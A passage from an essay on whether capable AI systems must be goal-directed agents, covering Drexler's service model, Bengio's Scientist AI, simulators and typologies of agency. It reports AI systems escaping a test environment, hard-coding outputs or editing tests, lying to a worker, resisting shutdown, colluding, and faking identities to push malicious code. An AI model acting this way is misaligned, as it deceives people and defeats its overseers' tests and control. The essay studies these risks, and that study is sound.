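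This kind of wanting comes in degrees, like the functional agency that Miehling and colleagues define. *The Road to Wanting*, also from the book's website, puts a thermostat near the bottom of the scale because it will run the heater indefinitely if its thermometer sticks at a low reading. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. A driver who has only memorised a list of turns will also get stuck when a road closes, but one who has learned the street map can find another route. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each small step from fixed routines towards prediction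 and planning improves performance, so evolution and training both keep producing such steps.

Some experimental evidence links persistence and adaptability to performance. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of such traits and compares models' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The results are preliminary, and models that are better overall may simply do better on both. The results also concern adaptability during a task, which a system could have without any lasting goal.

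The argument is strongest for unpredictable tasks. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page from the book's website, allows that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, if the cure is a simple drug and the AI has good intuitions about drugs. Yudkowsky and Soares think curing cancer is more likely to need a determined, strategic system, and curing ageing more likely still. The connection between capability and wanting is close to necessary for unpredictable tasks that a system must see through to the end, but this is because Soares defines wanting as roughly what success at such tasks looks like. He says himself that the point seems almost tautological.

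It is much less clear that a lasting goal follows. Suppose that on Sunday the shop's owner asks the agent to restore the old database. If the agent was only following instructions, it will work just as hard to undo what it did on Saturday. It wanted the new database in Soares's sense, yet the owner could change what it wanted with one sentence. Arguments about AI risk require a system whose goals people can't easily detect or change. Soares expects that a system good enough at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle, but that is a further prediction, which the definition of wanting doesn't establish.

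The persistence may also come partly from outside the model. The software around a model can repeatedly prompt it for the step that would best complete the migration, and the same model might respond just as well to prompts about a very different goal. Defenders of Soares can rightly say that the model and its software together still want the migration, but a person can edit the software's instructions much more easily than a goal that training has built into the model.

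A well-known test of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how easily observers can give the model too much credit. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* describes the model thinking up a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. But Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, recounts that the testers had suggested hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit, so the plan was largely theirs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted the model to reason about its answer, and it made up the excuse that it had a vision impairment.

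A critical review published alongside Soares's post accepts that long-horizon ability and goal-directed behaviour go together, but describes three ways to avoid disaster. An AI might want to act with integrity strongly enough to override its other goals. Developers might build an AI whose wants don't extend to betraying people in new situations. Or people might stay involved and decline to build fully autonomous systems.

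### What training on outcomes rewards

Persistence could be useful without any actual system acquiring it. The argument from training explains how systems would acquire it. Developers now train language models partly with verifiable rewards, which means that a program can check the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on some code. The model attempts a problem several times and the checker scores each attempt. In a simple version of the method, the training procedure compares each attempt's reward r with the average for the group:

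advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then makes outputs like the successful ones more likely and those like the failures less likely.

If the model succeeds more often when it rereads an error message or tries a second approach, training will strengthen those habits, even if nobody rewards persistence separately. The habits can carry over to new kinds of task. During a computer security exercise, OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type, broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

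Training strengthens successful cheating in the same way. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by writing code that returned the expected values without solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests to make its code pass. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this.

The earliest language models were trained only to predict text. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* says that models moved beyond pure prediction with ChatGPT. In an example from *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the book's website, a model may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word but still write a different punchline, because its later training discouraged swearing.

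Yudkowsky and Soares add that even pure prediction would probably lead to steering eventually, because a good predictor has to direct its own attention and can sometimes make its predictions come true by changing the world. The first reason is plausible, but it concerns steering inside the computation. The second doesn't apply to training on a fixed text, where the model's guess has no effect on the next word, so influencing the world never improves its score.

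Training on outcomes makes agency likely, especially when the tasks vary too much for a memorised routine to work. It also gives a reason to expect an agent's preferences to be about results in the world, which the coherence axioms alone do not. But developers don't have to train AI this way. They could, for example, have people rate each hour of a system's work by how sensible it looks, without waiting to see how the project turns out.

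It is harder to say whether this training produces lasting goals. An attempt usually ends when the checker scores it, so training doesn't reward the model for caring about what happens afterwards. This favours a system that does what its current instructions require and no more. But good scores are rewarded on every task, even though the instructions change. A system that does well across thousands of different tasks might come to want high scores, or something that usually comes with them, and would take that goal into every new task. Claude's cheating is consistent with such a goal, but equally consistent with a habit of passing tests by the easiest available route.

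Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from what its developers intended, because something similar happened in evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants but gave them separate desires for hot meals and popular friends, and people later invented birth control. Kraus objects that AI developers can pause to check on progress, try clever test cases and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. This is a good reason to doubt that AI goals will differ as much from what was intended, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI systems will have goals.

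### Agency by definition

Some researchers include agency in the meaning of general intelligence. Calderonio collects several such definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in 2007 that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the system's policy and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. If general intelligence means a high value of Υ, a generally intelligent system must be good at achieving goals.

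This guarantees only a minimal kind of agency, because every policy gets a score, even one that picks its outputs at random. The goals also come from outside the system, since each environment supplies its own rewards. Andrea Roli and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2022, writing that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its own goals without human intervention. So even researchers who make agency part of general intelligence disagree about whether the goals must be the system's own.

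Other definitions leave goals out. Kraus describes artificial general intelligence, in its loose everyday sense, as a system with a wide range of human-level cognitive abilities. A system that could answer any scientific question better than the experts, but did nothing else, might fail Legg and Hutter's test despite being enormously capable. Calderonio treats the bar exam that OpenAI gave GPT-4 as a sign that the field measures intelligence through agency, but a system can pass an exam just by answering the questions. The argument from definition therefore shows only that a system needs agency to count as intelligent under some definitions. It doesn't establish which systems people will build or how they will behave.

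Calderonio himself denies that AI systems act at all. He imagines an automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. In his view, they haven't decided anything, because they are executing a program that allowed for such adaptations, and unlike a living organism they couldn't have ignored the button. He is mainly concerned with who is responsible for the result, but the button matters less for predicting what the factory will do. We can predict how the robots will respond to the next missing part by asking what would still produce a working car. By that standard the factory is an agent, even though its goal came from the people who built it.

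## The view that high capability does not require agency

The car factory is an agent because it keeps producing cars when something goes wrong. A lot of valuable work doesn't need this persistence. Someone who asks for a translation, a proof or a forecast wants a correct answer, and a system might give extremely good answers without trying to bring anything about in the world.

Researchers have described three ways AI could be highly capable without agency: dividing the work among many limited services, building a system that only explains and predicts, and treating language models as predictors of text. Designing a drug trial is a useful test of all three because it takes expert knowledge and many decisions. If a hospital wants to test a new migraine drug, for example, someone has to decide which patients to enrol, what dose to give them, how many patients the trial needs and when to stop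 it.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One of Drexler's main examples is a superb AI translator, which might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would use it only to turn one text into another. It would then stop, and its task would not depend on what readers did with the translation.

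The collection becomes general because some services build other services. If no system can read a new kind of brain scan, development services can find out what doctors need, build a model and test it. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. AI research consists of tasks that people now do, so AI can take over more and more of them and speed up the research. In Drexler's model, the improvement happens across a research industry rather than in a single self-improving machine, as Omohundro imagined, and the systems that build translators are separate from the translators.

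Drexler thinks people overlook the possibility of highly capable AI without agency because they model AI on themselves. A person learns by acting and carries the lessons into the next task, but AI developers can separate learning from acting. Self-driving cars send their experience to a central development process, which trains better software and distributes it to every car, so no car has to learn by itself. Even the rational agent of decision theory began as an idealised human decision-maker, and Drexler says it still fills a "mind-shaped slot". The coherence axioms don't rule out his model either. A system that acts only once can't show inconsistent preferences, so it satisfies the axioms without having a lasting goal.

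Drexler describes how services could divide the work of engineering design, and a hospital could design the migraine trial the same way. A conversational service asks the hospital's staff what they want to learn and turns their answers into a technical specification. Another service generates possible trials, simulates each one and scores it for cost, risk and the chance of detecting a real effect. A rival service looks for flaws. A model that predicts human disapproval flags a design that would leave patients in severe pain without their usual medicine. The staff, an ethics committee and a regulator then choose among several designs with different advantages. The services make thousands of small decisions, such as discarding a design with too few patients, but people make every decision that commits the hospital to something.

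Drexler gives the same answer to Soares, who warns that a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give all of cancer research to one system. Biomedical research already consists of many tasks, and laws and professional rules typically require human oversight of the most sensitive ones.

The industry has since moved away from part of this picture. More than four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. Its author had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Drexler extended his model to language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems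 of services. This is a fair reply, because a service is a task that a system performs, and one language model can perform many tasks. But shared models weaken one of Drexler's safeguards. He relies on rival services to catch each other's mistakes, and says this requires diverse systems. If the service that designs the trial and the one that criticises it are copies of the same model, they may have the same blind spots.

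### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that could be highly intelligent without pursuing goals. In their account, agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities.

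Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another, other things being equal. One example is a program that classifies medical scans. Suppose 30% of scans of a certain kind show a tumour. A program trained with the usual logarithmic score does best by reporting a 30% chance of a tumour. If its developer gives tumours twice the weight in the score, it does best by reporting (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 46%. The weighted program has a slight preference built in, whereas the unweighted one only describes the data.

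Scientist AI would have two parts. The world model generates theories that might explain the data D, and gives each theory T a probability. That probability depends on how plausible the theory was to begin with and how well it predicts the data:

P(T given D) ∝ P(T) × P(D given T)

The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

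P(Y given X and D) = Σ P(T given D) × P(Y given X and T), summed over every theory T

The exact sum is usually too large to compute, so a neural network would approximate it. The system is meant to give calibrated probabilities, so that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. It would also treat a published claim only as evidence that someone wrote it. A report that a drug works might exist because the drug works, or because the author was mistaken or stood to profit from the claim.

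For the migraine drug, suppose the data fit two theories equally well. Either the drug works for everyone, or it works only for people with a certain gene variant. The hospital can afford one trial:

| Patients in the trial | Chance of success if the drug works for everyone | Chance of success if it needs the variant | Expected information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the variant | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
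| Without the variant | 90% | 10% | about 0.53 bits |

A trial on people with the variant can't distinguish between the theories. A trial on people without it has a 50% chance of success (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). Success would raise the probability that the drug works for everyone from 50% to 90%, and failure would lower it to 10%. Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose experiments, favouring those likely to reduce uncertainty the most. People would then run the trial and add the result to the data.

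The system can work out which trial would be most informative, but the hospital has to decide whether the knowledge is worth running it, since people without the variant might take a drug that does nothing for them. Another copy of Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that a design will cause harm and blocking the design if that probability exceeds a threshold that people have chosen.

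Bengio and colleagues rely on several features to stop the system from becoming an agent:

- Each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, given the world model, so the system can't choose between answers for their effects.
- Training uses a fixed objective and never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it answers.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
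- Users can ask about a hypothetical world in which the system's answer has no influence.
- The world model favours short theories. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and would probably make its predictions worse as well.

Only a perfectly trained system would always give the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues expect a real network's errors to shrink as it gets more computing power, but they say the possibility of hidden goals needs more research.

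Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit that is developing Scientist AI. In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and named drug discovery as a possible use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper that Bengio's team released that July. The paper sets out a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. In a non-technical overview, LawZero also argues that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. The case in these publications is mainly theoretical and doesn't settle whether a full-scale Scientist AI could match the models that companies already sell.

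### Language models as simulators

A language model that has only learned to predict text may already be capable without being an agent. Human writing is full of people who want things, so a good predictor has to work out what they would do next. To continue a detective story, it needs to predict the detective's reasoning and, a page later, perhaps the murderer's. Some alignment researchers call such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The model has neither the detective's goal of catching the murderer nor the murderer's goal of escaping.

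Bengio and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match human text isn't goal-directed. They add that people can use it in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into the prompt. The model then produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

The hospital could give such a model the heading of a trial protocol by an experienced statistician and let it write the rest by imitating the statistician's work. When it reaches the dose, the model might give 50 milligrams a probability of 0.6 and 100 milligrams a probability of 0.3. Ordinary software then draws one of the options at random, and the model writes the rest of the protocol as though the statistician had chosen that dose. If the heading had described a company desperate to get its drug approved, the same model might have written a trial likely to miss side effects.

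A model imitating a statistician predicts what a statistician would write, which may not be true. An agent that a model depicts can also do real damage if someone carries out the agent's plans. Bengio and colleagues want to train Scientist AI from scratch partly because a model that imitates people might take on human-like agency.

The simulator account also fits today's products less well than it fitted the earliest language models. Bengio and colleagues say that further training on human ratings typically makes a model goal-directed. A chatbot's helpful persona may have started as one character among many, but later training has made it far more likely to appear than any other.

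### Whether "agent" is the right concept

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) think the concept of an agent brings human assumptions into AI research and may be holding it back. They call current AI agents "agentic", meaning that they give an impression of agency. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means living things. They want more research on world models, on intelligence spread across many interacting parts, and on materials whose physical properties do some of the computing.

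Their evidence comes from a systematic review of the literature and a graph of how its concepts are connected. They find that researchers define agency in conflicting ways that are hard to measure, and that some definitions would include thermostats or even soap bubbles. They also report that a gap persists between theoretical criticism and the systems engineers build, and that the most influential current debates are about human-centred bias. Because this evidence is about what researchers write, it can show that the concept is disputed, but not that researchers would get further without it. Showing that would require comparing actual systems.

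Gardner and Baulin also argue that words such as "belief" and "goal" add nothing precise to a description of a neural network, which is a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. But a precise description of every particle in Dennett's stockbroker would still leave out the fact that the stockbroker ordered shares. Gardner and Baulin point out that active inference, a theory that gives agents explicit beliefs and preferences, can take more computation than reinforcement learning. That may be a reason to build agents without explicit beliefs, but not to do without agents, since reinforcement learning produces them too.

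### A predictor in a loop

Anyone with access to a good predictor can use a short program to turn it into an agent. The program repeatedly queries the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, and carries out each answer. Today's AI agents run a language model in a similar loop.

Suppose a drug company gives such a program the goal of getting the migraine drug approved. When too few patients enrol, the program queries the predictor about what a good trial manager would do, then writes to forty more clinics. When several patients faint, it queries the predictor again, and the answer is to stop enrolling people prone to fainting. The predictor has no goal and keeps no memory of earlier queries. But the predictor and the program together choose actions for their expected effect on a goal, so the combined system is an agent.

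Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say a user could create such an agent by accident. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones, but they don't think technical measures can be enough without laws and treaties. Drexler also accepts that services could be used to build dangerous agents, and thinks someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have extremely capable advice and security services to defend themselves with.

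Running a predictor in a loop to make it an agent is a serious safety problem, but this objection also supports part of the view that high capability does not require agency. If a short program can turn a predictor into a capable agent, the predictor must already have had most of the capability. The program adds the ability to keep working on a task until it is finished. A drug trial, for example, can take years, during which patients drop out and suppliers fail, and somebody has to keep finding ways to finish it. Drexler and Bengio leave that work to people, so their designs still depend on human agents. High capability without agency is therefore plausible for work that ends in an answer, but much less plausible for long, unpredictable projects that AI has to complete alone.

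In practice, a lot depends on whether people will stay involved when machines could act faster and more cheaply without them. Drexler expects speed to matter most in tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. For strategic decisions, he argues that a system that could make an excellent choice could also offer several excellent options, and a leader could pick one quickly. He also expects senior people to hold on to their authority. His argument is more convincing for a government's military strategy than for the thousands of smaller decisions in running a trial, which a manager may be glad to delegate.

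### Answers that change the world

Even a system that only answers questions can affect events, because people act on its answers. Suppose the hospital asks how likely its trial is to recruit enough patients. If the system publishes a forecast of 90%, other clinics join and the trial has a 90% chance of recruiting enough. If it publishes 10%, clinics stay away and the chance is only 10%. Both forecasts are accurate. If f(q) is the chance of success after a forecast of q, then a forecast is accurate whenever:

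q = f(q)

When several values of q satisfy this equation, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one is chosen, and whatever does determine it also influences whether the trial succeeds. A system that tried to maximise its accuracy over many years would be more worrying, because it could become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues reply that fixed training data would never reward a forecast for changing the outcome. They would also ask the system for the chance of success if nobody saw the forecast, which has only one answer, say 60%. But that forecast may no longer be accurate once the hospital publishes it. The hypothetical situation must also be possible. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X), so if X has no chance of happening, the formula gives 0/0 and the system could answer anything. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the guardrail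 reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable.

The choice of questions can also reintroduce goals. A company that asks how to get its drug approved will receive different help from one that asks whether the drug works, though in both cases the goal comes from the company. A network that selects experiments raises a harder problem because it has its own standard to meet, and tampering with a source of data might appear to yield a lot of information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the experiments the network can propose. They also admit that asking for complete action plans could bring back the risk of the system pursuing dangerous means to an end.

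Drexler discusses a similar problem with advice. Suppose one trial design would help 100 patients but has a 30% chance of being accepted by the ethics committee, while another would help 60 and has an 80% chance. An adviser that maximises the expected number of patients helped will recommend the second, since 0.8 × 60 = 48 and 0.3 × 100 = 30. It could raise the expected number further by misleading the committee into accepting the first. Drexler would instead score each design by what would happen if the committee accepted it. The first design then scores 100 and the second 60, and persuading the committee doesn't improve the adviser's score.

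For this to work, the score must measure the effects of acceptance. If only rich hospitals accept complicated designs, those designs may seem better than they are because rich hospitals get better results anyway. Drexler sees a different weakness. Customers may prefer advisers that tell them what they want to hear, and competition would then favour the manipulative systems he wants to avoid.

### When services act together

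A collection of services might also behave like a single agent. Suppose the drug company keeps any new version of its design service that leads to more approvals, and applies the same test to the services that recruit patients, analyse results and write to regulators. Each service still does one job and stops, but the company is selecting versions that work well together. The collection may therefore become good at winning approval, partly by understating side effects, even if no single service has that goal.

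Drexler calls the case for treating a system of AI services as one agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one utility function, and rational agents can end up with an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. A user can take a question to a service's competitor, which would be impossible if the services were one mind. Services that are fixed functions can't negotiate with one another or adapt to help another's plans. Drexler adds that strong optimisation for a task tends to remove unrelated activities, because they use up resources.

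These are good reasons to think that services don't have to merge into an agent, but weaker reasons to think that they won't. Drexler says that unintended agent-like behaviour needs further study because no clear line separates agents from non-agents. His point about optimisation also depends on how developers measure success. Playing down side effects is wasted effort if developers judge a service by the accuracy of its analysis, but useful if they judge it by the approvals it gets. Drexler thinks it possible, or even likely, that people will deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he considers these a particularly difficult problem.

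## The view that AI agents can have a form of agency unlike the human one

Even if people build agents with open-ended goals, as Drexler expects, those agents may differ from people in more than their goals. A person has one body, lives one continuous life, keeps much the same character across situations, tries to stay alive, and cares how things turn out. An AI agent could have some of these features without the others, so asking what a person would do in its place may give the wrong answer. This is easy to overlook because the features almost always occur together in people.

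### Features that people have together

Suppose a storm grounds an airline's flights and the airline must rebook 10,000 passengers. It runs 10,000 copies of one AI model, and each copy finds a seat for one passenger and then stops.

It is unclear how many agents the airline is using, because all the copies have the same numerical settings but each sees only its own passenger's messages. Levine gives a reason to doubt that two copies would compete for the last seat on a flight the way two human travel agents would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in economics, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested strangers will both defect and get 1 point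 each. But programs may be able to read each other's code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will get 3 points whenever it meets one, and no defector can exploit it.

Programs can also cooperate without being copies of each other. FairBot, another program Levine describes, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system of arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement. The relevant statement here is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Because the system can prove this conditional, it can also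 prove the statement, so both programs cooperate.

Proving anything about a large neural network is much harder than proving it about these short programs, but copies of one model may still predict each other far better than two strangers can. Levine warns that agents this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for.

The airline's copies have no continuous life either. Each one starts with no memory of other bookings and ends when its passenger has a seat. If a copy cares only about that booking, it has no use for money or influence that would take a month to acquire. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues more generally that an agent has reason to seek power only if its concerns extend far enough into the future for it to use that power. He thinks short-sighted agents could still do valuable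 work, such as monitoring other AI systems. He accepts that customers will want some agents to pursue results over years, but doubts there is a strong commercial reason to build one that cares about the whole future.

People's motives vary with their mood and company, but an AI agent's can vary much more. The same model could rebook passengers for an airline in the morning and help one of them sue the airline in the afternoon. Carlsmith thinks an AI that follows instructions would pursue long-term results only when its instructions required it. It might try very hard to achieve them because its instructions call for that, without valuing them for their own sake. An agent can also get its goals from another AI agent. Levine reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the site after adopting that goal from another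 agent, not from a human.

People usually want to stay alive for its own sake. Omohundro's argument gives an AI a different reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. If that is its only reason, it should stop resisting shutdown when staying on no longer helps with the task. A comment on the LessWrong post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* (2025) quotes an account of researchers who tested this by changing their prompts. When they told a model that another model would finish the task, or that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing, its resistance fell to zero. It even accepted deletion when they asked it to. This fits the idea that the model had no separate wish to survive, although it may simply have obeyed the most explicit instruction.

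People care about outcomes but also follow rules about what they may do, and an AI agent could go much further in either direction. Carlsmith describes an agent that refuses to tell a lie now even though refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. It checks whether each action is a lie and rejects those that are, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or even the number it tells. An agent that cared only about how many lies it told would tell one now to avoid the other five.

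### Companies and states

Companies and states are agents that already lack some of these features. A company can operate in forty countries at once, outlive its founders, merge with a rival, or close because its owners voted to. A state can pursue the same territorial claim for a century, through generations of officials. The behavior of both is still predictable from their goals.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews a dispute among philosophers about whether a company is itself an agent. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of many individuals into a decision that belongs to the company. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always begin with the members. In his view, only individual people literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and we talk about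 a company's intentions by analogy. Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, instead requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. List thinks suitably organised firms, courts and states meet this standard, and that electronic systems can too.

Velasquez's objection matters more for assigning blame than for predicting behavior. A supplier can predict whether a company is likely to drop it without knowing who or what holds the company's intentions.

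Companies are an imperfect guide to AI, however, because they consist of people. Levine suggests that the people in large institutions keep them roughly in line with human interests, and that the institutions' goals may drift if AI agents come to do most of the work. So although companies are evidence that an agent doesn't need a single body or a natural lifespan, they aren't evidence of how an agent would behave if none of its parts had human motives.

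### A typology of AI agency

Fourie's own proposal, from August 2026, classifies agency in three ways: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which he sorts by how widely people accept them:

| Combination | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | an adult who is responsible for a wrong | conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | an adult who signs a contract | conventional |
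| Collective, legal, non-human | a company that owns property and can sue | conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | a nation that bears guilt for past atrocities | contested |
| Collective, legal, human | a nation that owes reparations | contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | a company with moral duties of its own | contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | an AI system that can incur legal liability | controversial |
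| Individual, moral, non-human | an AI system that is morally responsible | controversial |

Fourie separates legal from moral agency because the standard for moral agency is high. Moral agency depends on an agent's inner motives and intentions, whereas a legal agent only has to be able to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood. A baby is a legal person who can own a house but can't sign a contract to sell it. Lawmakers could therefore recognise an AI as a legal agent without deciding whether it has a mind.

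Fourie is responding partly to recent security incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that during a security test, Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie expects that it will sometimes be hard to trace such behaviour to a particular human decision. Legal agency for AI could then add accountability beyond the responsibility that developers already have, though he leaves open how a program would be held accountable.

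The typology concerns an agent's legal and moral standing, so it explains little about how the agent chooses. It also requires us to tell an individual from a collective, which is hard with the airline's 10,000 copies. If one copy committed fraud, a court would have to decide whether the other 9,999 were the same offender.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

A more radical view is that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, whatever our interests. Gold is one, since every gold atom has 79 protons. "Weed" is a useful category too, but we group weeds together mainly because gardeners don't want them.

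On this view, "agent" is a convenient label, like "weed", rather than a name for something with a single underlying nature, like "gold". Calling something an agent summarises many facts about how it processes information, models itself, keeps itself distinct from its surroundings and adjusts what it does. The summary works well for people, in whom these features usually occur together, but it may mislead us about an AI system that has only some of them. Derek Parfit held a similar view of personal identity. He thought that whether someone is still the same person depends entirely on other facts, such as the continuity of their memories and character, and that the question may have no clear answer when only some of those facts hold.

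If agency is a bundle of separate abilities, an AI system could keep gaining abilities without getting closer to any single ideal of agency. It might, for example, never rank some of its options against each other. This view undermines the common expectation that AI systems will become more like utility maximisers as they improve, which often comes from treating the utility maximiser as the true form of an agent and existing agents as imperfect copies of it.

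Critics can reply that this sets too high a standard for natural kinds. Biology has many useful categories with unclear boundaries, such as species, and both evolution and reinforcement learning tend to produce things that pursue goals. Companies also have strong reasons to build such systems. These are good reasons to keep using the concept of an agent, especially when looking for dangers. But they don't justify assuming, without separate evidence, that an AI that plans also fears death, or that one that calls itself "I" has stable motives.

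### Agents as active predictors

Some formal models of agency don't start from utility. Levine compares the utility maximiser with one of these, the active predictor, which comes from theoretical neuroscience. Both agents have a world model and form beliefs about the state of the world, which they can't see directly. Instead of a utility function, the active predictor has a goal distribution, which assigns a high probability to the observations it wants. It acts to bring those observations about. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

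The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so less probable observations are more surprising. The active predictor chooses the policy with the lowest score:

score = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ), summed over every time step t

The first term is the agent's expected surprise. In the second, I(zₜ; xₜ) is how much information the agent expects the observation xₜ to provide about zₜ, the hidden state of the world.

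Suppose an agent is choosing a restaurant, and its goal distribution assigns a probability of 90% to a good meal and 10% to a bad one. A good meal then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a bad one 3.32 bits. A familiar restaurant serves good meals 80% of the time, at random. A new restaurant has a 70% chance of always being good and a 30% chance of always being bad.

| | Expected surprise | Expected information | Score |
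|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar restaurant | 0.79 bits | 0 bits | 0.79 |
| New restaurant | 1.10 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.22 |

A utility maximiser with utility log g(x) would choose the familiar restaurant if it were eating out only once. If it were staying for a month, it might try the new one, because what it learned would help it choose later. It values information only as a means to better outcomes. The active predictor would try the new restaurant even on its last night in town, because it values information directly. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation.

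The active predictor can also save computation when it forms beliefs. Exact Bayesian updating may require a sum over every possible state of the world. The active predictor considers only a limited family of simpler beliefs, and adopts the belief q that minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL(q ‖ exact belief) − log P(x)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly q approximates the exact belief. P(x) is the probability the agent gave to the observation before it arrived, so it doesn't depend on q. Minimising F therefore selects the belief in the family closest to the exact one, and the agent can do this without first working out the exact belief.

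Without its information term, the active predictor would be a utility maximiser, since minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising the expected sum of log g(xₜ). It is therefore close to a utility maximiser with built-in curiosity. It may also not be very different from us. Neuroscientists developed the theory behind it to explain perception and action in living creatures. If they are right, people are active predictors too, and a pure utility maximiser is less human than an active predictor.

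### Agents with absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes an agent that departs further from expected utility theory, because it refuses certain acts regardless of how much good they would do. For each act, the agent calculates the expected weight of the duties it would break and the expected value of its outcome. It compares acts by the first and uses the second only to break ties.

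An agent that did exactly this could hardly ever drive to a shop, since every drive carries some risk of killing someone. Barrington therefore has the agent round the first number to the nearest multiple of n, where n depends on the context. Small enough risks round to zero, so the agent can then consider outcomes.

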